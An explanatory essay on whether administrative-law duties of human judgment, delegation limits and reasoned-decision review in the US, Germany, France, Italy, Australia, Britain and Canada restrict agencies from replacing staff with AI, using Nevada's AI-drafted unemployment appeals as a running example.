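# Legal requirements for human judgment in government agency decisions, and whether they limit replacement by AI

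## What does the law require of an agency decision, and how could that limit the use of AI?

Administrative law governs how public bodies use the powers a legislature has given them, such as granting pensions, licensing nurses and setting limits on pollutants. Many legal systems expect these bodies to stay within their statutes, have reasons for what they do and answer to a court. Some add a human-judgment requirement, a legal rule that a person, and not only a machine, must weigh and make the decision. Legislators and judges developed most of these duties when only people could do the work. AI systems can now read a case file and draft the ruling, so it matters what these duties require and whether a person must carry them out.

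### Rules, cases and the courts

In the United States, the main statute is the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) of 1946. It defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", except Congress, the courts and a few other bodies. The states have their own procedure statutes.

Agencies mostly act either by making rules, which bind a whole class of people from then on, or by adjudicating, which means deciding what a particular person or company owes or is owed. The federal limit on fine particles in outdoor air is a rule because it applies generally, not to a named party. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), by Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, reports that the latest revision changed one number and took three years, some 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Deciding a claim for disability benefits is adjudication. According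 to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026), a Social Security field office takes the application and checks the non-medical requirements, and then a state office gathers the medical evidence and makes the first decision.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) offers disability claimants much less than they might expect. It requires trial-type hearings in a minority of cases, and an administrative law judge or members of the agency must preside over them. It prescribes almost no procedure for the rest, known as informal adjudication. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, notes in its guide to the APA that informal adjudication is by far the most common form of government action. Harrington and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Informal Administrative Adjudication* that its procedures sometimes come from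 the program's own statute but more often from rules the agency wrote for itself, and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process sets a minimum when life, liberty or property is at stake. These procedures vary enormously. A veteran seeking benefits gets a hearing officer who must help develop the claim, while a visa applicant, one of millions each year, gets an interview or something similar.

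Some of these decisions involve discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. Setting the air-quality limit is an example, because more than one number could be lawful. A benefits claim often leaves less room for choice, because the statute fixes the answer once the facts are settled. But somebody still has to decide whether the doctor's letter is convincing or which witness to believe, and this takes judgment even where there is no discretion.

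An agency may have to defend its decision in court, whichever kind it is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the court works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which tests whether the agency reasonably considered the matter and explained itself. Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data, whether it overlooked an important part of the problem, and whether its explanation connects the facts to the choice. They may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and they consider only the grounds the agency itself gave. If the explanation is inadequate, the court will typically send the decision back or strike it down.

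The law requires agencies to give reasons and keep records because, Caputo argues, judges and legislators usually cannot tell whether a decision was right. They set up expert agencies because they lacked the expertise themselves. His earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), argues that procedural duties make up for some of that ignorance. A judge who does not know what the particle limit should be can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. This tests the quality of the decision only indirectly, so a well-documented bad decision can pass.

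### The claim

Some people see these duties as a welcome limit on substitution, which means using AI for work that agency staff used to do and keeping fewer or less skilled staff as a result. They argue that if the law requires a human decision-maker, an agency must keep some staff who understand the work, if only to keep its decisions lawful, and that those staff would be well placed to notice and correct an AI system's errors.

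Caputo observes that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce while adopting AI, which had more than 3,600 federal uses at the last count. A National Academy of Social Insurance task force on Social Security disability claims made "Prioritize human decision making" one of four guiding principles in its *Phase One Report Executive Summary* (2025).

But the argument has a gap, because a law can require a person to decide without requiring the agency to keep someone who knows the work.

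### A signature, a judgment, a lasting capability

A law on this subject might require a signature, with a named official approving the outcome and taking responsibility for it. It might require an official to judge the case by working from the underlying evidence to a conclusion, with the power to reject the AI's proposal. Or it might require the agency to maintain in-house expertise, so that its own staff can do the work, and tell good work from bad, without the tool or its vendor.

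Suppose a cook in Reno claims unemployment benefits and the state refuses because her employer says she quit. She says the employer had cut her hours to almost nothing, and she appeals. Under Nevada's old process, a state employee called a referee would hold a hearing, take evidence from both sides and issue a written decision. Under the new one, as The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described it in March 2026, a Google-run system reads everything from the hearing, checks the relevant Nevada law and writes the ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then sign off on it.

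*Transforming Public Service* (2025), by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, says that referees "retain complete decision-making authority" and that turnaround times have fallen by as much as 75%. But it is an award entry, and the newspaper found the tool still being tested on old appeals the following March, so the 75% figure is very unlikely to describe live cases. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says the department has since started using the tool and objects that claimants cannot opt out.

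Now imagine that the cook's referee opens the draft, sees that it reads well and cites a statute, and approves it. On paper everything is in order. A named official with full authority has issued the ruling, and the cook knows whose decision to contest. Yet nobody has weighed her case since the hearing ended. This is nominal sign-off, approval by an official who has not examined the matter independently of the machine's output. Complete authority to change a ruling does not prevent it, because authority only settles what the referee may do. (Nevada's referees do have one protection against it that many officials lack: they ran the hearing and heard the witnesses. An official who approves paper claims has only the file and the draft.)

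Part of the pressure to approve AI rulings without real review comes from the time that review takes. The Nevada Independent reports that a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours, while the AI takes five minutes to draft one and human review can add another 10 to 30. For the simplest appeals, a properly reviewed AI ruling may therefore take longer than one written by hand. Harder appeals offer more time to save, but longer review reduces the savings. Skip Daly, a state senator, doubted the promised efficiency for this reason and also feared that officials would "get comfortable" with the tool. Google's contract requires a system whose rulings state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that minimum, a referee who signed everything would sign one wrong ruling in ten, though the state hopes for somewhat better accuracy.

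Suppose instead that the cook gets a careful referee, who notices that the draft leaves out the cook's old work schedules, goes back to the evidence and reverses the result. The cook has then had a real judgment, based on independent review. The draft's error is plausible. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all of the appeal documents, though the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults. In this example, the referee knew what to look for because she had spent ten years writing such rulings herself.

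When she retires, her successor may have learned the job using the AI, which the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation already recommends for "onboarding" new staff. The successor could be just as conscientious, read every draft and overrule some of them, and still never have written a decision from scratch. For some years the agency would go on producing human judgments while gradually losing its ability to work without the AI. Nobody can yet know whether this will happen in Nevada, and a good tool might teach newcomers faster than the old apprenticeship did. Still, the department has reason to care, because the tool gives staff fewer occasions to practice a skill the department relies on. The contract's accuracy test depends on state workers who can recognize a correct ruling, and the department's plan for improving the system depends on referees' "expert decisions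 and feedback".

Public statements about AI in government tend not to distinguish between workers' judgment and the other qualities they bring to the job. The union that represents Nevada's state workers told The Nevada Independent that AI should never replace their "judgment, expertise, experience and skills". A rule that protected judgment could leave the other three unprotected.

### Direct and indirect mandates

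The law can push an agency to keep people involved in its decisions in two ways. A direct mandate explicitly requires a person to make the decision or review the machine's. An indirect mandate penalizes badly reasoned decisions without explicitly requiring human involvement, but an agency that wants its decisions to stand may need people who can reason about them.

New York enacted a direct mandate for human review in December 2024. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), barred state agencies from using automated systems for public benefits, or for any other purpose that materially affects people's rights or safety, without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its recommendations. These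 requirements go well beyond a signature, but the knowledge they cover is about the software. The definition does not require a reviewer to know unemployment law, and it does not explicitly require the reviewer to go back to the claimant's evidence.

The same act also barred agencies from using automated systems in ways that caused employees to lose their positions, and from transferring employees' existing duties to a machine. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical study from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, reports that the legislature repealed the human-review duty in February 2025, before it had taken effect, and that a second act restored part of it that December. The amending bill that Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) then removed it again. The job protections remained through each change and now extend to counties, towns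 and school districts, though they expire in July 2028. The act therefore keeps existing work with existing employees but no longer requires anyone to review what a machine recommends.

The Manhattan Institute objects that a ban on transferring duties blocks almost any productivity gain from AI, even where no one would lose a job or any pay. That is a serious drawback if the courts read the ban that broadly. The benefit to the public is less clear. Protecting jobs does not guarantee that an agency keeps its expertise, since it can keep its staff and let their training lapse. But staff who keep doing the work themselves will probably still know how to do it, so the half of New York's law that remains in force may protect expertise better than the half the legislature repealed.

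The duty to give reasons is the main indirect mandate for human judgment. Harrington and Sheffner note that even in informal adjudication, the APA generally entitles a person to notice of the grounds when an agency denies a request. If an AI system produced only a risk score, the agency would have little to put in that notice, and its staff would have to supply the reasoning. A system that writes fluent prose is a harder case because it can supply the grounds itself. Caputo adds that agencies must give the true reasons for what they did, not a plausible justification composed afterwards. If an AI recommendation settled the outcome and an official then wrote an explanation for it, even a good explanation may not be the actual reason for the decision.

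An indirect mandate also works only where a court can review the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency must have finished deciding, and the challenger must have suffered a concrete injury and must sue in time. The Service adds that courts cannot review a narrow class of decisions, such as most choices not to bring an enforcement case, because the statute gives judges no standard to apply.

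Within those limits, the prospect of a lawsuit does seem to influence agencies. Sewell wanted Nevada's tool to be accurate both so that eligible people would get their benefits and because the rulings "could end up in a court of law". Nevada delayed the launch while the department worked on the errors, which is roughly what one would hope for from the threat of review. But the effort went into improving the tool, which an agency can do without keeping any extra referees.

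## May an agency hand its decision to a machine?

A statute that creates a public power usually says who holds it, such as a minister, a commission or "the competent authority". The named official can seldom do all the work alone, so courts have long had to rule on subdelegation, in which an official or agency passes on a power that a statute gave it. Nearly all of these rulings concern subdelegation to people, companies or other public bodies. Some countries now have rules for machines, but elsewhere lawyers have to argue from the older cases.

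### The one who decides must hear

The best-known American case concerned the Kansas City stockyards. A 1921 statute required a "full hearing" before the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock. An examiner took the testimony and an Assistant Secretary heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

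In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, the agents had not had their hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Under the ruling, examiners could take evidence and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyze it, but the official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them. The case went back to the lower court, and the Supreme Court struck down the order in *Morgan et al. v. United States et al* (1938), mainly because the Secretary had adopted findings drafted by the government's own side, which the agents had never had a chance to answer.

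The arrangement in the 1936 case closely resembles nominal sign-off. The Assistant Secretary had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility without having heard it. An official who signs an AI draft unread leaves the same gap between the work and the responsibility. The department could have closed its gap by letting the Assistant Secretary decide the whole case, which the Court said would have raised only an ordinary question of delegation. An agency cannot do the same with software, because software cannot answer for a decision. (Nevada's referees would pass half of the *Morgan* test if it applied to them, since they run the hearings. The other half would depend on whether they weighed the evidence before signing.)

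*Morgan* applies more narrowly than its famous sentence suggests. The Court was interpreting a statute that required a full hearing, in a proceeding it compared to a trial and distinguished from "ordinary administration". Most informal adjudication does not require a full hearing. A weaker version of the idea appears in rulemaking. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a ruling that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider public comments. They think an AI's summaries could create the same problem. If so, the official need not read every comment, but someone has to know whether the summary is fair.

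### Passing power outside the agency

In *Morgan*, everyone involved worked for the same department. The leading case on delegating to outsiders is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, decided in 2004 by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks the established phone companies must lease to competitors. The answer varied by local market, and the FCC lacked the information to judge each one, so it left much of the decision to state regulators.

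The court struck the arrangement down. It held that federal officials may pass decisions to their subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but may not pass them to outside bodies, private or public, unless Congress has allowed it. The agency plainly remains responsible for a subordinate's decision, but when an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to blame, and the outsider may pursue its own goals. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), Stephenson, who was a law clerk when the case was decided, credits the opinion with bringing order to a confused area of law.

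Agencies may still make a permit conditional on a relevant local approval, hire outsiders to collect facts, or ask them for advice. The court cited a federal agency that hired a contractor to survey treatment centers but kept the final say on certifying them. It also warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and that a vague claim to have the last word would not make this lawful.

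The presumption in favor of internal delegation does not clearly cover an AI system, because an AI system is not a subordinate official. But an agency does not delegate its power when it uses a spreadsheet, and it could argue that AI is equipment too.

The court's reasons are more useful here than its categories. If a vendor trains the model and can change it, similar cases may start to come out differently without anyone at the agency having chosen that, which is close to the policy drift the court feared. An agency that controls and tests its own system can better answer that concern. The system's task also matters. A system that pulls test results from a medical file is gathering facts, while one that concludes that the claimant is disabled is applying the legal standard to the case. The D.C. Circuit objected to the FCC's plan largely because the states would have been applying the legal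 standard, with federal oversight that was "neither timely nor assured".

### Who can hold the power at all

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution adds a separate limit. The President appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were officers, because they held continuing posts and had significant powers, such as running trials and ruling on evidence. Because SEC staff had chosen the judge who heard the case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, Lucia won a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

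*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whose decisions to cancel a patent could not be reviewed by any superior in the executive branch. The Court held that only a principal officer could make such a final decision. It therefore gave the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office the power to review the judges' decisions, but said the Director need not review every one.

Neither case involved software, but nobody can appoint an AI system to an office, so a system with the powers of the judge in *Lucia* and no official above it would very likely be unlawful. An agency would reply that the official in charge holds the office and the system is only a tool. *Arthrex* supports that argument, because the Court accepted a power to review decisions as enough and did not ask how often an official would use it.

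### A private company's figures and the FCC's approval

In a 2025 case about phone bills, the Supreme Court came closer to the problem of nominal sign-off. Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC sets the carriers' contribution rate by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenues. For the first quarter of 2022, each carrier owed 25.2% of its projected revenue. A private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the projections. Under the FCC's rules, the projections are "deemed approved" if the Commission does nothing within 14 days of a public notice.

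Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, challenged the scheme and won in the Fifth Circuit in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024). The majority thought that the company in effect set the charge, "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp". It noted that the FCC had never made a substantive change to the proposed figures before the lawsuit and had no documented process for checking them. The FCC claimed three changes, but one was rounding, because some carriers' computers could not handle five decimal places, and the FCC had not initiated the other two. The timing also looked bad, since approval came only days before each quarter began.

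The Fifth Circuit drew three conditions for using a private body from earlier cases: officials must have the final say, actually exercise it, and closely supervise the private body. The court found that the FCC fell short on the first two. It said that Congress could not let Lockheed Martin set the defense budget by default, with the figure standing unless Congress changed it, and that the FCC likewise could not make law through silence. The court required the Commission to go beyond formal approval and "do something to demonstrate that it applied its independent judgment". It held the scheme unconstitutional because of the company's role combined with the breadth of the power that Congress had given the FCC, not because of this failure alone.

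The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rejected the lower court's account of the 14 days. On her reading, the Commission reviews the projections, revises them if necessary, and then sets and publishes the rate itself. The 14 days only give it a chance to reconsider, so the company's figures never take effect simply because the Commission failed to act.

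The rubber-stamp complaint failed too. Kagan wrote that it was enough that the company's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". She did not count how often the Commission rejected them, because a low number would not necessarily mean that it was not paying attention. Former commissioners had told the Court that the company shared its projections informally before submitting them, so the two sides may have settled their differences in private. There may also have been little to dispute, because the FCC's rules already fixed most of what the company had to estimate.

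### What the ruling means for an official who approves AI output

Suppose an AI system takes the company's place, a benefits official takes the Commission's, and the official approves every draft. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, that record would not prove that the machine had made the decisions, and the official's signature would probably satisfy the Constitution. The constitutional rules on delegation would therefore probably not stop officials from merely signing off on a machine's decisions.

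Kagan's point about counting rejections is fair and also applies to AI. The override rate is the share of cases in which the human reviewer departs from the machine's recommendation. One would expect a rate near zero from an official who never looks, but also from a careful official with a very good system, or from one whose colleagues corrected the system's faults in testing. The Fifth Circuit's approach would at least make the agency produce evidence that distinguishes these cases, such as notes of what the reviewer checked.

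The ruling may not cover every use of AI, because the company had so little to decide. It added up the carriers' figures and estimated the cost of programs whose rules the FCC had written. It could not make policy, and it had to ask the Commission whenever a rule was unclear. Anyone it had wronged could ask the Commission to consider the matter afresh. An AI system that judges which witness to believe would decide far more, and an agency would have to design it to refer doubtful questions to a person.

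The Court also took care to find that the Commission had acted. Some agencies might prefer to let AI decisions take effect automatically, with officials free to step in. That would look much more like the scheme the Fifth Circuit thought it was judging, which the Supreme Court did not say would be lawful.

The ruling also does not clearly displace *U.S. Telecom*, because it addressed a constitutional challenge by Consumers' Research, while *U.S. Telecom* concerned what a statute allowed. The D.C. Circuit's warning against rubber-stamping an outsider's advice therefore probably still applies, at least where a court regards the AI or its vendor as an outsider.

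Ascher and Lewis, who work at the legal policy group Governing for Impact, rely instead on the APA. They cite a plan from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations. They argue that an agency that worked this way would have given up its duty to deliberate. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, find nothing in the APA that prevents AI from recommending a policy. But they advise agencies to have the AI set out several options and let officials choose, instead of adopting a single proposal without further explanation. This advice also makes sense under delegation law, since an official who has picked from several options can more easily show that the choice was the agency's.

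Caputo, writing about AI governance, uses delegation law as a guide to what should be lawful. He suggests giving an AI system a limited task and clear instructions, much as Congress must give an agency a guiding principle, and perhaps having an accountable person accept or reject the result. The limited task resembles what the Supreme Court liked about the FCC's arrangement. The proposal doesn't settle how closely the accountable person must review the result.

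### Germany: no full automation where there is discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has been in force since January 1, 2017. It lets an agency use automatic systems alone to issue a binding individual decision if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the provision, and Ludwigs and Velling analyze it in a chapter on automated administrative decisions.

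Section 35a does not allow a machine to decide alone where the agency has discretion (*Ermessen*) or a margin of assessment in applying a vague legal term (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). German courts recognize a margin of assessment in areas such as grading examinations or judging whether a civil servant is suited to a post.

Where neither exists, the agency still needs permission from another law. For Germany's broadcasting fee, for example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters send fully automated fee notices, and repeats the condition about discretion. These notices are well suited to automation because the law fixes the amount and the same calculation applies to millions of households.

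The line in German law does not separate the cases that need human judgment from those that do not. A dispute like the Nevada cook's depends on whom to believe, but it normally involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, so section 35a would not stop a legislature from letting a machine decide it. Claimants like her get some protection from a separate duty to consider facts that a person raises and the automated process would miss, if they matter to the individual case. A bill from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, paired this duty with the text of section 35a, and German federal law also contains it.

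Tax and social security, where governments make many routine decisions, have their own codes. These codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. They do not separately ban automating discretionary decisions, though the need for discretion would be an obvious reason to involve an official.

Section 35a applies only to decisions made entirely by machine, so an official with discretion may consult an AI system. Under general German law, the official must still use that discretion, and courts treat a failure to do so as a legal error. An official who only signs what the machine proposes therefore risks a legal challenge, though the challenger would have to show that this happened.

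The Act may soon change. In a June 2026 progress report, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) said it aimed to put a bill revising the Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year. The planned changes include rules on permits that count as granted when the authority fails to respond in time. Such a permit needs no decision from an official or a machine. The Fifth Circuit understood the FCC's "deemed approved" rule the same way. In Austria, a draft law published by Parliament would provide a legal basis for fully automated written decisions.

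### France and Italy: conditions on the algorithm

France's Constitutional Council was more permissive of full automation. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 12, 2018, it upheld a law that widened the government's power to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, because of the safeguards around that power. The agency must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If secrecy rules prevent that explanation, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. A person can appeal to the agency, which must decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. The algorithm also may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

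The Council also said that an agency must understand its system well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the system handled their case. The Council concluded that an agency therefore may not decide solely on the basis of an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This limit predates today's language models. The ban on self-revising algorithms may not cover a model whose parameters stay fixed while an agency uses it, because such a model does not revise its own rules. The duty to explain could be the bigger obstacle. An agency can print the reasons a language model writes, but those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer.

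The Italian cases began with a school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home to jobs they had ranked low, while others with weaker claims did better. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers in judgment 2270 of April 2019. The court accepted automation in principle, but it required the ministry to be able to show how the algorithm worked and officials to make any discretionary choices in advance, when they set the software's rules.

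In judgment 8472 that December, the same court drew on European data protection law to set out a principle of non-exclusivity. The decision process must include a person who can check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The court also saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. Italy thus allows AI to do work that Germany's section 35a reserves for officials, provided a person can intervene.

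Italy's parliament went further in Law 132 of September 2025. Article 14 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves the power to decide, and sole responsibility for the outcome, with a person. This rules out decisions by AI alone, but it is less clear whether it also prohibits an official from accepting every AI recommendation despite having the power to refuse.

### Australia and Britain: whose decision is it?

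An Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Mr. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle the account, including the interest. An officer had entered some details, and a computer had produced the letter from a template. Mr. Pintarich borrowed money and paid the lump sum. The tax office then said it had never agreed to waive the interest.

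The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Two of the three judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. Nobody had considered waiving the interest, so the letter did not record a decision, whatever its wording. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation and that an agency should not be able to disown messages its own systems had sent to the public.

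*Pintarich* is an awkward precedent for people who want human-judgment rules to protect the public, because the judges insisted on human thought and the taxpayer who had trusted the letter lost. A claimant whose benefits a machine had refused might use the same reasoning to argue that no valid refusal existed. But an agency could equally use it to escape an automated approval it regretted.

Australian statutes often avoid the difficulty by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. The *Migration Act*, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, recommended reforming the law on automated decisions. The government began consulting on a general framework for such decisions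 in November 2024.

British law can also treat one person's decision as another's. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Lord Greene said that ministers had far too many duties to perform in person, and that an official's decision was in law the minister's own. The minister remained answerable to Parliament, including for giving important work to somebody too junior.

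The *Carltona* principle does not obviously extend to software. It assumes that a minister chooses an official and can be held accountable for choosing badly. Arguably, though, a minister can answer to Parliament for a bad computer system just as well as for a bad appointment. Parliament has sometimes settled the point by statute, as in the *Social Security Act 1998*, which allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. That provision would hardly have been needed if *Carltona* already covered machines.

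### Canada: rules that tighten with the stakes

Canada's Treasury Board regulates federal departments through its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, revised in June 2025. The directive covers both systems that help officials decide and systems that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact on people) to Level IV (very high impact).

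Under Canada's directive, the system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Higher levels also require fuller explanations of the outcome and more review of the system by outside experts. The level depends on the decision's possible effects on people, such as how serious they are and how hard they would be to reverse, not on whether the official has discretion. A machine could therefore decide a trivial discretionary permit in Canada but not under Germany's section 35a. The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the Treasury Board can change it without going to Parliament.

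### How the systems compare

None of the seven legal systems generally prohibits an agency from using AI to prepare a decision that a person then makes. They differ in how they treat decisions that a machine makes alone, and in how much they require of a person who approves a machine's work.

| System | May a machine decide alone? | What must a person do when AI prepares the decision? |
|---|---|---|
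| United States | No general rule; the cases concern people and outside bodies | Keep the final say; consider the evidence where a statute requires a full hearing |
| Germany | Under section 35a, only with legal permission and no discretion or margin of assessment | Actually exercise any discretion |
| France | Yes, with safeguards, but not with an algorithm that revises its own rules unchecked | Decide appeals without relying solely on the algorithm |
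| Italy | No | Be able to check and reject the result, and take responsibility for it |
| Australia | Where a statute allows it; otherwise doubtful after *Pintarich* | Reach a conclusion of their own |
| United Kingdom | Some statutes allow it; *Carltona* concerns officials | *Carltona* sets no standard of review |
| Canada (federal) | At Levels I and II | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV |

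Germany's general procedure act bars full automation for a class of decisions, and Canada bars it for decisions with serious effects. Italy objects to automation without a person in charge. France permits automation without a person in charge if the agency can explain the system and offers an appeal that isn't decided by the algorithm alone. American and British delegation law has no specific rule for machines. The only limit in Australia's general law is that a decision requires a mental process, and Parliament can set that requirement aside by statute.

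An official could satisfy several of these rules with a nominal sign-off. The Italian and Canadian texts put a person in charge of the decision but don't specify how closely that person must review it. The German duty to exercise discretion and the *Morgan* duty to appraise the evidence require more, because an official who has full authority and signs every page can still breach either one. But both duties cover only some decisions, and they can be enforced only if someone can show what the official did before signing.

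## Would a US court strike down a rule or decision that an AI wrote?

Arbitrary-and-capricious review covers far more federal decisions than the *Morgan* duty to weigh the evidence. Courts applying it examine the agency's reasons and record, not who or what drafted them, so they would be unlikely to strike down a rule just because an AI wrote it. They would have good grounds to do so if the AI reasoned badly, and perhaps also if the evidence showed that no official had thought the matter through.

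### The four errors

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Department of Transportation had required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, but it dropped the requirement in 1981 because most carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach and leave off. The Supreme Court sent the repeal back because the department had given no reason for not simply requiring airbags. The Court also held that repealing a rule takes the same kind of justification as adopting one, which matters now that officials want AI to help them repeal rules.

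Under *State Farm*, an agency normally fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it entirely overlooked an important part of the problem, as the department overlooked airbags. It also normally fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or if its conclusion is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

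Ascher and Lewis link these errors to known faults of language models. A model that loses track of a long record may misstate the evidence, and a loaded prompt may lead it to play down a serious objection. Algorithms can also produce absurd results. One that Arkansas used to assess disabled people's care needs cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The federal act did not apply because Arkansas is a state, but a judge using the *State Farm* test could easily have struck down that decision.

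That example comes from Arvind Salem, who worries most about improper factors. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, he argues that an agency cannot be sure a forbidden factor had no effect on a model's output if nobody can tell what affected it. This is harder to tell with commercial models, because vendors often keep their training data secret and much of it comes from social media. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a model to propose an air-quality limit. The Clean Air Act forbids the agency to consider cost when it sets such a limit, but the model has surely processed a great deal of text about the cost of clean air, and nobody could prove that this text had no effect on the proposed limit.

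The same is true of EPA staff, who also know that clean air costs money. Salem accepts this, and says that courts have responded by checking an agency's procedures instead of its officials' thoughts. But he thinks AI deserves less tolerance, because an agency can operate without AI but not without people. People also swear an oath of office, and whistleblower protections let them speak up. These differences are real, but officials who use an AI system are still under oath and can still speak up. The objection is therefore much stronger where nobody examines the system's output.

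### Defending the tool

Agencies relied on computer models long before language models existed. Courts made the agencies explain each model's assumptions and methods, defend the parts that challengers attacked, and recognize its limits. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld pollution limits for new coal-fired power plants that the EPA had based partly on computer forecasts. The court accepted such methods with some safeguards, including a requirement that the agency, not the computer, keep "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision".

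People on both sides of the AI debate now quote that line. Ascher and Lewis take it as support for requiring substantive human involvement. They argue that an agency that uses a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results. In their view, signing off on an error-prone tool without this explanation would itself be arbitrary.

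Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a more permissive view in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*. He thinks an agency can meet its responsibility by validating the tool, which means showing that it does the job reliably. He sees almost nothing in administrative law against letting a validated tool do important work, even, in theory, helping to make policy. He adds that an agency that deliberately ignored a tool proven to outperform people would "almost certainly" be acting arbitrarily. If courts agreed, the test that now encourages agencies to keep people who can reason could one day push agencies to replace those people with AI.

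For most rules, though, his condition is very hard to meet. Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone, and it confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He says the head of the EPA could not lawfully adopt that number just because ChatGPT recommended it. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare other possible limits and explain its choice, much as it does today. It also could not check the answer by counting how often ChatGPT gets such questions right, because the EPA sets basically one national standard per pollutant.

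A benefits office, by contrast, decides the same kind of question thousands of times, so it can compare a tool's answers with those of experienced staff. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical in which the Social Security Administration does this. The agency trains a model on past disability claims and finds that it is as accurate as staff in clear cases. The agency then lets the model approve the claims most likely to succeed and send the least likely to the back of the queue.

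*Machine Rulemaking* argues that the agency could probably satisfy a court with data on how it designed, trained and tested the model, but that this data would not guarantee sensible decisions later. For example, a model might start delaying only people named Daniel. A human official would realize that something had gone wrong, and would also know that a manager or judge might ask for an explanation. Officials get tired and have biases too, though *Machine Rulemaking* points out that a model trained on their decisions may copy those biases. Still, an agency can rerun its model on the same thousand files every month to see whether anything has changed, which would be impractical with human staff.

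*Machine Rulemaking* therefore proposes that agencies publish yearly reports on their models' error rates and odd results, and that people be able to challenge the continued use of a model, not just the rule that introduced it. Congress would probably have to create these duties. Until then, people can ask for such reports when an agency proposes a rule, or petition the agency to repeal the rule later, but courts give agencies wide leeway to refuse petitions.

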